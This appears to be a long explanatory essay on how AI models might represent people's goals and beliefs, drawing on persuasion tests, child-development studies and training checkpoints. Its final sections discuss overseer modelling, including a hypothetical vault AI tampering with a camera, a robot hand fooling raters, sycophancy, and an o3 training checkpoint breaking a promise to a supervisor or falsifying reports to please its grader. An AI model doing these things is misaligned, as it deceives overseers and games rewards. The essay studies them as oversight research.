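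The 65% result is some of the best evidence that a language model can combine goals and beliefs, at least when it is given both in writing. To win, o3 had to work out which proposal the target would choose after learning each new fact, given what the target valued and already knew. But this could have been mostly arithmetic, because the values and effects were laid out like a table.

When the target's mind was hidden, o3 was much worse at finding out what it needed to know. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 effects, compared with 6.1 questions and 2.5 effects for humans. It often seemed to reveal effects before it knew enough to choose them well. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between situations and behaviour rather than a causal understanding of minds. They also accept that it may have struggled with long plans, or with a target that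 volunteers nothing. These explanations are at least as likely as the first, because o3 succeeded when it could see the target's values and knowledge.

In a second experiment, people took the target's role and received a bonus for choosing according to values the researchers assigned. o3 now succeeded 51% of the time when the target's values and knowledge were hidden, compared with 34% for human persuaders. People may volunteer information that the program would not have revealed, and they respond to rhetoric. A model can therefore be good at changing users' minds without inferring what they want and believe.

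Newer models do better on related tasks. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues asked six models to make a character believe something by moving objects and sending people into different rooms, without verbal persuasion. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the human participants. All the models and the humans did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. These tasks specify only the belief the character should end up with, and the character's goals play no part. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 also adapted better than people to opponents who reasoned at different depths in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where the rules fix what the opponent wants.

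### A request to fix the wrong file

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that some dates are wrong and asks it to fix the date format in `report.py`. In the user's program, `report.py` produces a monthly report and `export.py` produces a spreadsheet. Some users have the two files mixed up. The table shows which file each user would ask the agent to change.

| | Knows which file is which | Has the files mixed up |
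|---|---|---|
| Wants the monthly report fixed | `report.py` | `export.py` |
| Wants the spreadsheet fixed | `export.py` | `report.py` |

A request to change `report.py` could come from a user who wants the monthly report fixed, or from one who wants the spreadsheet fixed and has mixed up the files. The agent should do exactly what the first user asks. For the second user, the same edit would leave the spreadsheet wrong and might break a report that was fine. The agent can't tell from the request alone which user is asking. But if the user said earlier that the dates looked wrong in the spreadsheet, the agent can infer that the user wants the spreadsheet fixed and has named the wrong file.

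The file that needs changing depends on the user's goal and the facts, while the user's request and reaction depend on their goal and beliefs. An agent that tracked only the goal and the facts might change `export.py` without saying so. The user would then open `report.py`, find it unchanged and conclude that the agent had ignored the request. An agent that also represented the user's mistake could foresee this and explain, before changing anything, that the spreadsheet comes from `export.py`.

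The four cases in the table would also make a good test of whether a model combines goals with beliefs. A model that assumed every user knew which file was which would predict the request correctly in only two of the four cases, and so would a model that ignored what the user wanted. A brief search of papers from 2025 onwards found no test of language models that pairs each goal with each belief, as these cases do, for users or for avoidance stories like the one about the sick kitten. Doering and colleagues' pedestrian network has separate parts for goals and beliefs, but it isn't a language model. In Moore and colleagues' game, both the target's values and its knowledge vary, but the win rate doesn't show which of the two a losing persuader misjudged.

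### Serving the goal or echoing the belief

An agent that edits `report.py` for the user who wants the spreadsheet fixed is following the user's belief at the expense of the user's goal. This is closely related to *sycophancy*, which Kwon, citing work by Sharma and colleagues, describes as deferring to a user's stated belief over the truth. Andreas's account suggests one way sycophancy could arise. People who state a false belief usually go on to write things that fit it, so a model trained to continue their text should do the same. To help them, a model has to use its representation of their belief to understand the request and anticipate their reaction, but use the facts to decide what to do.

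A model can also fail a user by acting on the wrong goal. In Kwon's experiments, the edit that stopped models from giving unwanted feedback also made them give less feedback to users who had asked for blunt criticism. The share of these users who received feedback fell from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 77% to 7% and 80% to 12% in two Qwen models. In effect, the edited models treated people who wanted to hear about flaws as people who wanted praise. Kwon warns that such edits could make models sycophantically withhold useful criticism. The percentages come from artificially edited models, so they don't measure how sycophantic these models normally are.

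A model may agree with a user's false statement because it has the facts wrong too. It may also represent the facts correctly but fail to use them, as GPT-5 often failed to use correct information it had about the characters in SimpleToM. Or it may have inferred that the user wants agreement, and agree in order to serve that inferred goal. The rate of agreement doesn't show which of these is the cause. They need different remedies, since better information about the facts would help only with the first.

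Holmov and colleagues' method could help test the third explanation, because one of their 13 attributes is whether the user is seeking the truth, confirmation, or a way to persuade others. Researchers could change this attribute and see whether the model becomes more likely to agree with a false statement. But with 37% leakage, they would struggle to show that this attribute caused any effect. To distinguish the first two explanations, they would also need to read both what the model represents as true and what it represents the user as believing from the same conversation. Zhu and colleagues trained such a pair of probes for characters in stories, and the wrong-file request would be a good case for trying them on users.

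## How far the evidence from children applies to trained networks

It is tempting to expect networks to develop as children do. The argument for this can be set out in four steps:

1. Children can predict people from their desires before they can predict them from false beliefs.
2. This order comes from the structure of the prediction problem, not from the limits of young children.
3. A network trained on human behaviour, or on text about it, faces the same problem.
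4. The network will therefore form separate representations of goals and beliefs, and the one for goals will come first.

The last step contains two predictions, one about the order of learning and one about whether the representations are separate. The first three steps support the second prediction less, because even a firmly established order of learning is weak evidence about whether the representations are separate.

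### Wicked desires

Critics of the first step argue that children come to understand both desires and beliefs at around four. A toddler who hands over the broccoli may think only that broccoli is good for adults, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas.

*Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* (Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with desires that are plainly bad. A puppet called Tom says that Monkey should tear up Frog's painting. Monkey puts it on a shelf instead, out of Tom's sight, and the experimenter asks the child what Tom wanted Monkey to do. A child who can think only about what is good should find this question as hard as one about a false belief.

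The 61 children were between two and a half and four years old. Of the 31 younger ones, 21 passed the task about wicked desires and only six passed a standard false-belief task. The older children did about equally well on both. *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?* (Proft, Hoss and colleagues, 2021) also reports that 81 three-year-olds were better at reporting conflicting desires than false beliefs, although they had trouble using an opponent's desire to choose their own moves in a competitive game.

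Remembering a statement about someone's mind is apparently not trivial at this age, so the desire task is not necessarily easier just because the child only has to remember what Tom said. In a pilot study, Schünemann and colleagues asked children to recall a stated belief in the same way, and the children's scores correlated strongly with their scores on the standard false-belief task.

Among the older children, four passed only the task about wicked desires and five passed only the one about beliefs. We would expect this pattern if the two abilities were separate. The evidence is weak, though, because each task had only two trials. A child could fail the desire task by forgetting what Tom said, and had a one-in-four chance of passing the belief task by guessing.

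### The problem or the child

The second step is harder to establish. Steglich-Petersen and Michael (2015) argue in *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning* that a child who understands only desires can do much of what we use the concepts of desire and belief for, while a child who understood only beliefs could do far less. For example, if you know that Jill wants her ball, you can usually predict where she will look, but if you know only where she thinks it is, you can't tell whether she will go there.

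*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument using memo, a programming language for modelling how people reason about one another. Its commands include "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A "thinks" command has to contain further statements that describe the world as the other person sees it, but a "wants" command doesn't, because the program can look ahead to what might happen next.

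Without "thinks", the language can still model the child who hands over broccoli, but it can't represent a false belief. Suppose a sweet box contains a pencil, and a friend who hasn't looked inside has to guess the contents. At best, the reduced language can give the friend access to the real contents, so it wrongly predicts, as three-year-olds do, that the friend will say "pencil".

This shows how the order *could* come from the problem. Chandra and colleagues assume, for the sake of the example, that three-year-olds fail because they can't represent false beliefs, which the experiments with simplified tasks put in doubt. What counts as simple also depends on the programming language. In memo, a belief adds complexity because it needs a second description of the world. The language models in the experiments on Maya's jar seem to avoid most of that complexity by keeping both "tea" and "coffee"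 available and selecting one when they reach the question.

Other explanations of the order don't depend on the structure of the problem. Proft and colleagues mention two that are familiar from the research on children: the self-control needed to attribute a false belief, and children's greater practice with conflicting desires. A third is that everyday explanations tend to mention only the desire. We say that a man does painful exercises "because he wants to stay young" and leave out his belief that they work.

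The need for self-control may not apply to a network at all. The other two causes depend on experience, so they would apply only if the network's training data resembled a child's experience in the relevant ways.

### Following models through training

Developers of some open models publish *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in its training. Two groups have used them to find out when models start to pass false-belief tasks. Both used the same 192 passages, written for an earlier study. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while David either watches or is out. It ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers check which place the model assigns the higher probability.

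*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared the Pythia and OLMo 2 model families. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, performed at about chance at every size up to 12 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 models were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, didn't improve either, despite its 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7 and 13 billion parameter OLMo 2 models improved, late in training, so success required both a large enough model and enough text.

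The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to report plain facts before beliefs. It could reliably say what David believed only after it had learned to report where the wine started, where it ended up and who had moved it. But it never learned to say who had originally put the wine in the garage, and tended to name Marta.

The model also made mistakes about Marta's beliefs. She moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is. Yet after "Marta thinks", the model favoured the garage, and did so more strongly when *David* had missed the move. David's ignorance seems to have affected the model's answers about Marta, as we would expect if the model had a signal that marked somebody's belief as out of date without recording whose. The experiments by Sahin and colleagues did not rule this out, though they used different models.

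Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, also followed OLMo 2 through training. The model scored above 80% on a grammar test after seeing 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on false-belief questions only after 12.5%. (The paper describes this as about 25 times as long, but the percentages imply 250 times.) Its grammar scores then stayed stable, while its false-belief scores fluctuated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of the main phase of training, before any fine-tuning.

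| Parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The 94% in the third row is mostly an effect of the word "thinks" rather than a sign of mastery. After that word, the 13-billion-parameter model chose the old location in 94% of the passages where the character had missed the move and in 81% of those where the character had seen it, a difference of only 13 percentage points.

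The same calculation for "goes to get" gives differences of 2, 4, 44 and 58 points, from the smallest model to the largest. So larger models take more account of what a character saw. The verb partly hides this, and it also explains much of why larger models do worse when the character's belief is true, which is the reverse of what happens in young children.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues think the effect comes from how people use the verb. We tend to say that Alex "thinks" Bo went to the store when we doubt it, and that Alex "knows" it when we don't. To test whether the models' internal response to the verb changed their answers, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the two wordings in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Adding this difference to passages with "goes to get" made the model answer with the old location more often, whether or not that was correct.

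Fine-tuning for conversation partly corrected the models' poor predictions of what a mistaken character would do. Further training for reasoning strengthened the effect of the wording. These results combine several model families with different training methods, so they don't isolate the cause.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the passages to 41 open models and compared them with 613 people who had each completed one passage. People also chose the old location more often after the verb "thinks", and the effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models. A learner could therefore pick up the effect from patterns in text alone.

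Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to what the character saw, and the effect was larger in people than in any of the models. The best model answered 74.5% of passages correctly, compared with about 83% for people. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics, as captured by these models, account for some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to beliefs. Their main sample had no model much larger than 32 billion parameters and none of the leading closed models, so it can't show how much a larger model could learn from text.

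### Goals before beliefs is still untested

David wants the wine in every version of his story, so these experiments can't show whether a model learns to use a character's goal before it learns to use the character's beliefs. A search found no studies that measured both abilities at successive checkpoints, so the central prediction of the argument from children is untested.

Some evidence comes from fully trained models. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025), in *EgoToM*, showed models videos from wearable cameras and asked about the wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. The models came close to human accuracy on goals but not on beliefs or next actions. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See*, found that models were good at recognising people's intentions but worse at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position.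 Larger models were no better at the second task.

Both results fit the idea that goals are easier to infer than beliefs. But a video of someone filling a kettle gives strong clues about the person's goal and few about their beliefs. Working out what another person sees also requires spatial skill as well as an understanding of minds. In the persuasion dialogues, GPT-4o did worse on questions about Alice's desire than on questions about her belief, so which one looks easier depends heavily on the questions. Even a fair comparison of fully trained models would not show which ability developed first.

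### Learning from text written by adults

The third step is the claim that networks face the same problem as children. One difference is that language models learn from text by people who already explain behaviour in terms of mental states. A child has to work out that a mistaken person has a belief at all, whereas a model is trained on many sentences that state what someone thinks. The model might therefore learn about beliefs as early as goals.

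Training text is also unrepresentative of everyday beliefs. Most everyday beliefs are true and people rarely mention them, whereas writers mention a belief when it is doubtful, mistaken or important to the plot. This may explain why OLMo 2 and young children have opposite biases. Young children tend to treat a belief as true, but the 13-billion-parameter model usually treats a belief introduced by "thinks" as false, even if the character saw everything.

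Children also learn from language, so this difference is partly one of degree. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite evidence that children's mastery of certain grammatical forms and verbs is linked to their success on false-belief tasks. Chandra and colleagues suggest that hearing such verbs may be one way children acquire the concept of belief.

Another difference is that children have needs. Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine, reports a speculation that children talk about desires before beliefs because asking for things brings food and comfort, while stating a belief may bring nothing. If that partly explains the order, it gives no reason to expect the same order in a language model, because training doesn't reward correctly predicting "wants" more than correctly predicting "thinks".

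A trained network also has nothing like the slow growth of self-control that children show between the ages of two and five. It does have to favour one answer over another, and a model with too little capacity may do this badly. But more training doesn't make it more patient or better able to hold back a response, so an explanation based on a child's maturing self-control doesn't directly apply to networks.

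Networks also learn from far more text than children do. Rivière and colleagues note that their models first performed above chance after far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. The extra text could make separate representations of goals and beliefs more or less likely. It covers more combinations of the two, which should favour separ
 representations, but it also lets a large model memorise more combinations individually, which reduces the benefit of separating them.

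### The case for a shared problem

Despite these differences, the structure of the problem may well matter more than whether the learner is a child or a network. People are usually right about the facts, so any predictor gains little from representing their beliefs until it has learned the common cases and has enough examples of people being wrong.

Chandra and colleagues describe a 2006 model by Noah Goodman and others that starts with a simple theory of how people act and switches to one that includes beliefs when the better predictions outweigh the extra complexity. The model has no body or immature self-control, but it still changes theories in the same order that children seem to.

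Results from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model give some support to this view. When it had to predict where a character who was mistaken about an object's location would go, it chose the real location 96% of the time, which is the error a typical three-year-old makes. The passages mentioned each location last equally often, so the model wasn't just repeating the more recent one. A learner can therefore make this error without having a child's brain, whatever causes it in children.

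The resemblance is incomplete, though, because the wording of the question matters much more for the model. In the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, children did about equally well whether they were asked where a character would look or what the character thought. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4% on the first kind of question and 56% on the second. A child who lacks the concept of belief should fail both, and so should a model that uses only the facts. The model has therefore learned something about the phrase "David thinks" that it doesn't use to predict what David will do.

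These results support, at most, the conclusion that networks tend to learn about facts before they learn about false beliefs. This order is part of the sequence in children, so it makes the prediction about goals more plausible. It doesn't test that prediction, because a model can learn where the wine is without representing what David wants.

### Beliefs and photographs in three systems

Whether a learner has a separate mechanism for representing beliefs is a different question from when it learns to represent them. Researchers have investigated the first question in children, adult brains and language models by comparing how they handle false beliefs and out-of-date photographs.

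Deborah Zaitchik introduced the photograph task for children in 1990 and found that preschoolers had at least as much trouble with it as with false beliefs. That suggests a general difficulty with representations that conflict with the facts. But in 1992, Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported that most of the autistic children they tested passed the photograph task and failed the false-belief task. The two tasks can't depend on exactly the same abilities if some children consistently pass only one.

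In adults, brain scans point to some specialisation. Sahin and colleagues summarise research showing that a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs, although they also cite work that questions this. Chandra and colleagues write that the brain's language areas respond equally to stories about mental and physical representations. They suggest that these areas extract information from a story and pass it to more specialised areas when the story is about minds.

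The language models looked more general, with largely the same attention heads responding to out-of-date beliefs, photographs and Python lists. But the two kinds of experiment tested for different things, so the results don't show that people have a specialised system for beliefs and models don't. According to a study that Sahin and colleagues cite, activity in the brain region carries the content of a person's belief and does not depend on whether the belief is true. The divergence heads respond mainly to whether the belief is true and carry little of its content.

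A brain or a network could have both a general-purpose detector of outdated information and a specialised store of what people believe. The methods for studying them also differ, since a brain scan measures how active a region is, not how the region affects the answer.

None of this shows whether goals and beliefs are represented separately. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) adapts the brain-imaging approach to language models. Its target stories are about false beliefs and desires, and its controls include outdated photographs. Comparing the targets with the controls could find parts of a model that respond to mental states in general. To find out whether the same parts handle both desires and beliefs, researchers would also have to compare the desire stories with the belief stories.

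### Borrowing the tests but not the explanation

The methods of child psychology apply to networks much better than its findings do. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) used experiments with children to guide their tests of early question-answering models. The logic of a false-belief story is the same for a child and a network. Matched stories about desires and beliefs would allow a fair comparison of how well a network handles each, and a version in which the character sees the object being moved can expose a model that always answers with the old location.

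What passing a false-belief test shows depends on what else could have produced the right answers. Psychologists can be fairly sure that a four-year-old has not read thousands of stories about objects that move while someone is out of the room, but they can't assume this about a language model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked that the exact passages were absent from OLMo 2's training data, but still suspect that the largest model learned the general pattern of such stories.

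Failing a test may also mean something different for a model than for a child. A child who fails the story about the transparent bag probably has trouble with beliefs, but many of the models' errors disappear once the story spells out what Sam can see. *Understanding Large Language Models* also reports Meulen and colleagues' argument that we should expect theory of mind to take a different form in a system that perceives and processes the world differently.

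The control questions show that the tests rely on assumptions about children. In the false-belief task used by Schünemann and colleagues, the experimenter first checked that the child knew where the ball was at the start, where it was now and who had moved it. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answers questions like these well, but it fails when asked who put the object in its first location. The experimenters had no need to ask this because they had just told the child where the boy put *his* ball. A test for networks therefore has to check even what a children's test can leave out because every child finds it obvious.

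## Predicting an overseer's judgement

So far, the agent in the code-review example has only needed to predict what the manager will decide. But an AI system that submits work to an overseer may also need to predict what the overseer wants, and what the overseer would decide with better information.

### Three predictions about one approval

In that example, the first manager is 95% sure that the code works, and values working code at +10 and broken code at −30. The agent, which knows about the missing test, puts the chance at 20%. It can predict three things:

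- *Actual approval* is what the manager will approve. At 95%, approving seems to be worth +8, so the manager will approve.
- *Informed approval* is what the manager would approve with better information. At 20%, approving is worth −22, so the manager would reject.
- The manager's *goals* are what the manager wants, which is working code and, even more, no broken code.

What an informed manager would approve can differ from what best serves the manager's goals. The code has a one-in-five chance of working despite the missing test, in which case an informed manager would have rejected exactly the code they wanted. The best option for the manager's goals can also be one that nobody has offered. If the agent restored the test, fixed whatever it caught and became 98% sure that the code worked, approving the new version would be worth +9.2, which is better than approving or rejecting the present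 one.

A predictor with separable inputs can work out informed approval by keeping the manager's goals (+10 and −30) and changing the manager's belief from 95% to 20%. A lumped model has no separate belief to change, so it can predict only actual approval unless its records include cases where the manager found out about a missing test. Those cases would help only with missing tests. The records contain no reactions to kinds of problems the manager has never discovered, and informed approval matters most for those problems.

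### Replacing a belief

The agent could replace the manager's 95% with its own 20%. Or it could add one fact to what the manager already knows, that someone removed a test, and predict how the manager's confidence would change. The two methods can give different answers. As with the earlier bug report, the manager's confidence would fall to 20% only if a test removal were 76 times as likely with broken code as with working code. A manager who has seen people remove tests for harmless reasons might think it only five times as likely. Their confidence would then fall to 79%, still above the 75% break-even point, and they would approve.

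The agent can check a prediction about the effect of a single fact by telling the manager that fact and seeing how they respond. If the agent uses its own 20% estimate instead, it treats "informed" as meaning "agrees with the agent". If it has misjudged the code, it will also be wrong about what a well-informed manager would do.

Both methods assume that new information leaves the manager's goals unchanged. If the manager also learns that a hospital relies on the program, they might now rate broken code at −300 instead of −30. Neither the original −30 nor the wish for passing tests was a basic goal. A predictor that had instead stored the manager's concern for patients could treat the news as a change in the manager's beliefs.

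Other changes are harder to describe as new beliefs. A manager who spends a week with people whose work the bugs have ruined may come to care more about bugs, even if a report could have given them the same facts. What this manager "would approve if better informed" then depends on how they get the information, so an agent that chooses how to inform them partly determines what they would approve.

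The replacement also carries over any mistake about the manager's goals, and past behaviour is often not enough to identify those goals. The doubtful manager from the earlier comparison approved the same code for different reasons, and would still approve at 20%.

Finally, the agent has to express what it knows as something the manager could believe. That is easy when the agent knows that a test is missing, but an AI system may understand some situations using concepts its overseer doesn't have.

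### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans make the video look good by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that this will happen, but people watching the video will see only a safe diamond.

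People would judge the plan differently if they had this *latent knowledge*. One way to get it is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's latent knowledge into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with its prediction of what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

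| Is the diamond still in the room? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| Later: a hidden swap for a fake | No | No | Yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator have the same training error when every label is correct, so training error can't be used to distinguish them. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. Suppose a coding agent learns to answer "Does this code work?" from a manager's own answers, and the manager is wrong about one change in a hundred. A human simulator could match every answer, while a direct translator's correct answer about that one change would count as an error.

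The human simulator supplies the overseer's belief, which is needed to predict actual approval, and the direct translator supplies the facts, which are needed to predict informed approval. A language model may well have both, since the models in the Maya's jar experiments kept both "tea" and "coffee" available.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect better training data, and look for a case in which each would fail. For example, a person could operate the vault, devise tampering that would fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose this person could exploit any of a hundred software weaknesses and picks one. An observer who checks only a few of the others will miss it, so a reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, would do well in training and still fail when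 the AI system exploits a weakness that nobody understands.

AI assistants could teach people more science so that they understood more of these weaknesses, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor did, and the predictor would still understand more than people did. Alternatively, a search could find the new picture of the world that would best help people predict the videos. That picture might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could not use it to answer questions about either.

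This last difficulty is called *ontology mismatch*. Translation is sometimes easy: if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, and a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", the reporter can look up which points hold the diamond. If no translation exists, the agent has no belief that it could substitute for the overseer's.

All of these counterexamples describe possible worst cases, not what usually happens. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and that the direct translator might be simpler to learn. Later studies found that researchers can often use probes to detect whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. But they have to know the right answers to score a probe, so this evidence mostly concerns facts that people can check.

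### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, approach the problem from the evaluator's side. They ask what an evaluator's feedback reveals about the evaluator's values if we know what the evaluator believed when giving it. In their theory, feedback is a sum over features of the AI system's behaviour:

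feedback(*o*) = Σ belief(*o*, *f*) × value(*f*)

Here *o* is what the evaluator observes, such as a video, and *f* is a feature, such as the robot grasping a ball. Belief(*o*, *f*) is how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present, and value(*f*) is how much the evaluator likes it. The true worth of what the system did, *t*, uses the same values but replaces beliefs with facts:

worth(*t*) = Σ presence(*t*, *f*) × value(*f*)

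The manager's +8 has this form. The two features are "works" and "broken", which the manager believes to degrees of 0.95 and 0.05. Replacing the first formula with the second is the same as moving from actual to informed approval.

Lang and Forré illustrate the idea with an incident from 2017. Researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball. This looked like a grasp from the camera's position, so people rewarded it.

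To see how the formula corrects this, suppose the only features that matter are grasping the ball and hovering in front of it. An evaluator scores two videos of a hovering hand. The scores are invented for this example.

| Video | Evaluator believes | What the hand did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | It grasped the ball | Hovered | 1 |
| From the side | It hovered | Hovered | 0 |

A method that ignores the evaluator's beliefs attributes the score of 1 to hovering and trains the hand to hover more. A method that is given those beliefs attributes the 1 to grasping, because the evaluator thought the hand was grasping. It learns from the side view that hovering is worth 0, so it can infer that the behaviour in the front view, which scored 1, was actually worth 0.

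The method needs the side view. With the front view alone, it would learn that grasping is worth 1 but nothing about the value of hovering, because the evaluator never believed the hand was hovering. It could not rule out that the evaluator likes hovering more than grasping.

### When feedback reveals values

Lang and Forré prove a general condition for recovering the worth of everything the system might do. List the features of each possible behaviour, and list the features the evaluator believed were present in each observation. It must be possible to build every list of true features by adding up multiples of the believed ones:

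presence(*t*, *f*) = Σ *z*(*t*, *o*) × belief(*o*, *f*), for every feature *f*

where the sum is over observations and each *z* is a number. If we multiply both sides by the evaluator's values and add up over features, the left side becomes the true worth and the right side becomes a sum of feedback:

worth(*t*) = Σ *z*(*t*, *o*) × feedback(*o*)

In the robot example, the true features of hovering are the ones the evaluator believed were present when watching the side view, so the value of hovering equals the score for that video. If nothing is known in advance about the evaluator's values, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

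The evaluator can be wrong about many observations and still satisfy this condition. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reviews code and cares about four features, one of which is a security vulnerability. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability, their feedback will be the same whether they hate vulnerabilities or love them. A system trained on this feedback could learn to add more of them. One sample in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability is enough to correct this.

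Suppose valid code with an unnoticed vulnerability scores +2, and similar code with an obvious one scores −8. The evaluator must value a vulnerability at −10, so the first sample is also worth −8, despite its score. An overseer can therefore miss some faults, but must recognise each kind of fault at least sometimes. This is a real limit, because Christiano and colleagues worry about the faults that people never recognise.

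Knowing something about the evaluator's values in advance can help determine some of what feedback leaves ambiguous. In an example from Lang and Forré, the evaluator sees a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, but only from below, so an arrangement and its upside-down mirror image look the same. A bonus for pressing the button in one arrangement and an equal penalty in its mirror image would cancel out in every view, so we could never detect them from feedback. If we know that the evaluator doesn't care which way up the scene is, we can rule out such a pair and recover the correct values.

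The manager's values can be recovered in the same way. If the manager rates approval at +8 when 95% sure and at −22 when 20% sure, then the value of working code, *w*, and of broken code, *b*, must satisfy

0.95*w* + 0.05*b* = 8 and 0.20*w* + 0.80*b* = −22

The only solution is *w* = 10 and *b* = −30, which rules out the doubtful manager. This works because the ratings are numbers and we assumed we knew the manager's confidence each time. Approvals and rejections give less information, and the manager's confidence is usually the hard part to find out.

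### Using an imperfect model of the evaluator

Nobody has a complete list of the features a real evaluator cares about, or of what the evaluator believes about each one. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a substitute model is good enough. They say a substitute *covers* the true model if, for any values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both the feedback and the true worth that would result. If the substitute also satisfies the condition for recovering worth, any values in it that fit the feedback will give the right worth for every behaviour. A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

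A substitute covers the true model if each of the evaluator's features equals a fixed weighted sum of the substitute's features, both for what the evaluator believed and for what really happened. A model that describes a robot in far more detail than the evaluator does could meet this condition, as long as some weighted sum of those details gives the evaluator's feature "grasped". The sum only has to exist, even if nobody can write it down. Ontology mismatch is the worry that it might not exist.

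Lang and Forré suggest using the activations of a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, as the features:

1. Adapt a foundation model to understand things as the evaluator does, and run it on what the evaluator saw.
2. Train a simple probe to predict the evaluator's feedback from the activations. The probe's weights play the part of the evaluator's values.
3. Run the original model on a full record of what the AI system did.
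4. Apply the same weights to these activations to estimate the true worth.

This method replaces the beliefs inside a network and treats the weights as the goals. Lang and Forré suggest adapting the model by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint. If the evaluator's only disadvantage is seeing less, they could show the model only what the evaluator sees.

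The proposal calls this adaptation its most speculative part and includes no experiments. A prompt may change a model's output but leave the facts in its activations, as the questions about Maya's beliefs did. If "the code is broken" can still be read from the activations when the evaluator approves the code, the probe may learn that broken code is good, which is the mistake the method was meant to prevent.

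Small errors in a model of the rater may not matter much. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a learning method with separate numbers for how competently a rater chooses and how much the rater knows about the environment. Data from a single environment can't determine the rater's knowledge, but the method still worked when the researchers gave it the wrong value. Representing knowledge as a number is much less demanding, though, than modelling a rater's false belief about a particular piece of code.

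### Changing what a model thinks its grader rewards

All of this assumes that a trained system would use its model of an overseer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change their behaviour to suit what they believe is rewarded by their grader, an automated process that scores their outputs during training. A model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models beliefs that put the grader's rewards in conflict with the developers' intentions.

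The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might treat the statement as false or recognise the prompt as a test.

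The deliberate conflict between grader and leaders prevents a model from assuming that they want the same thing. In early experiments, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about only one party, and the models applied what they had learned to others, which the researchers call *belief transfer*. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leaders must agree with the law, and adopted the style.

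The tested checkpoints come from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so they are not the released model. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish its work without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
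|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it more honest when they said that honesty earned rewards. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

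The researchers then used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the rise happened only because later checkpoints were better at absorbing documents.

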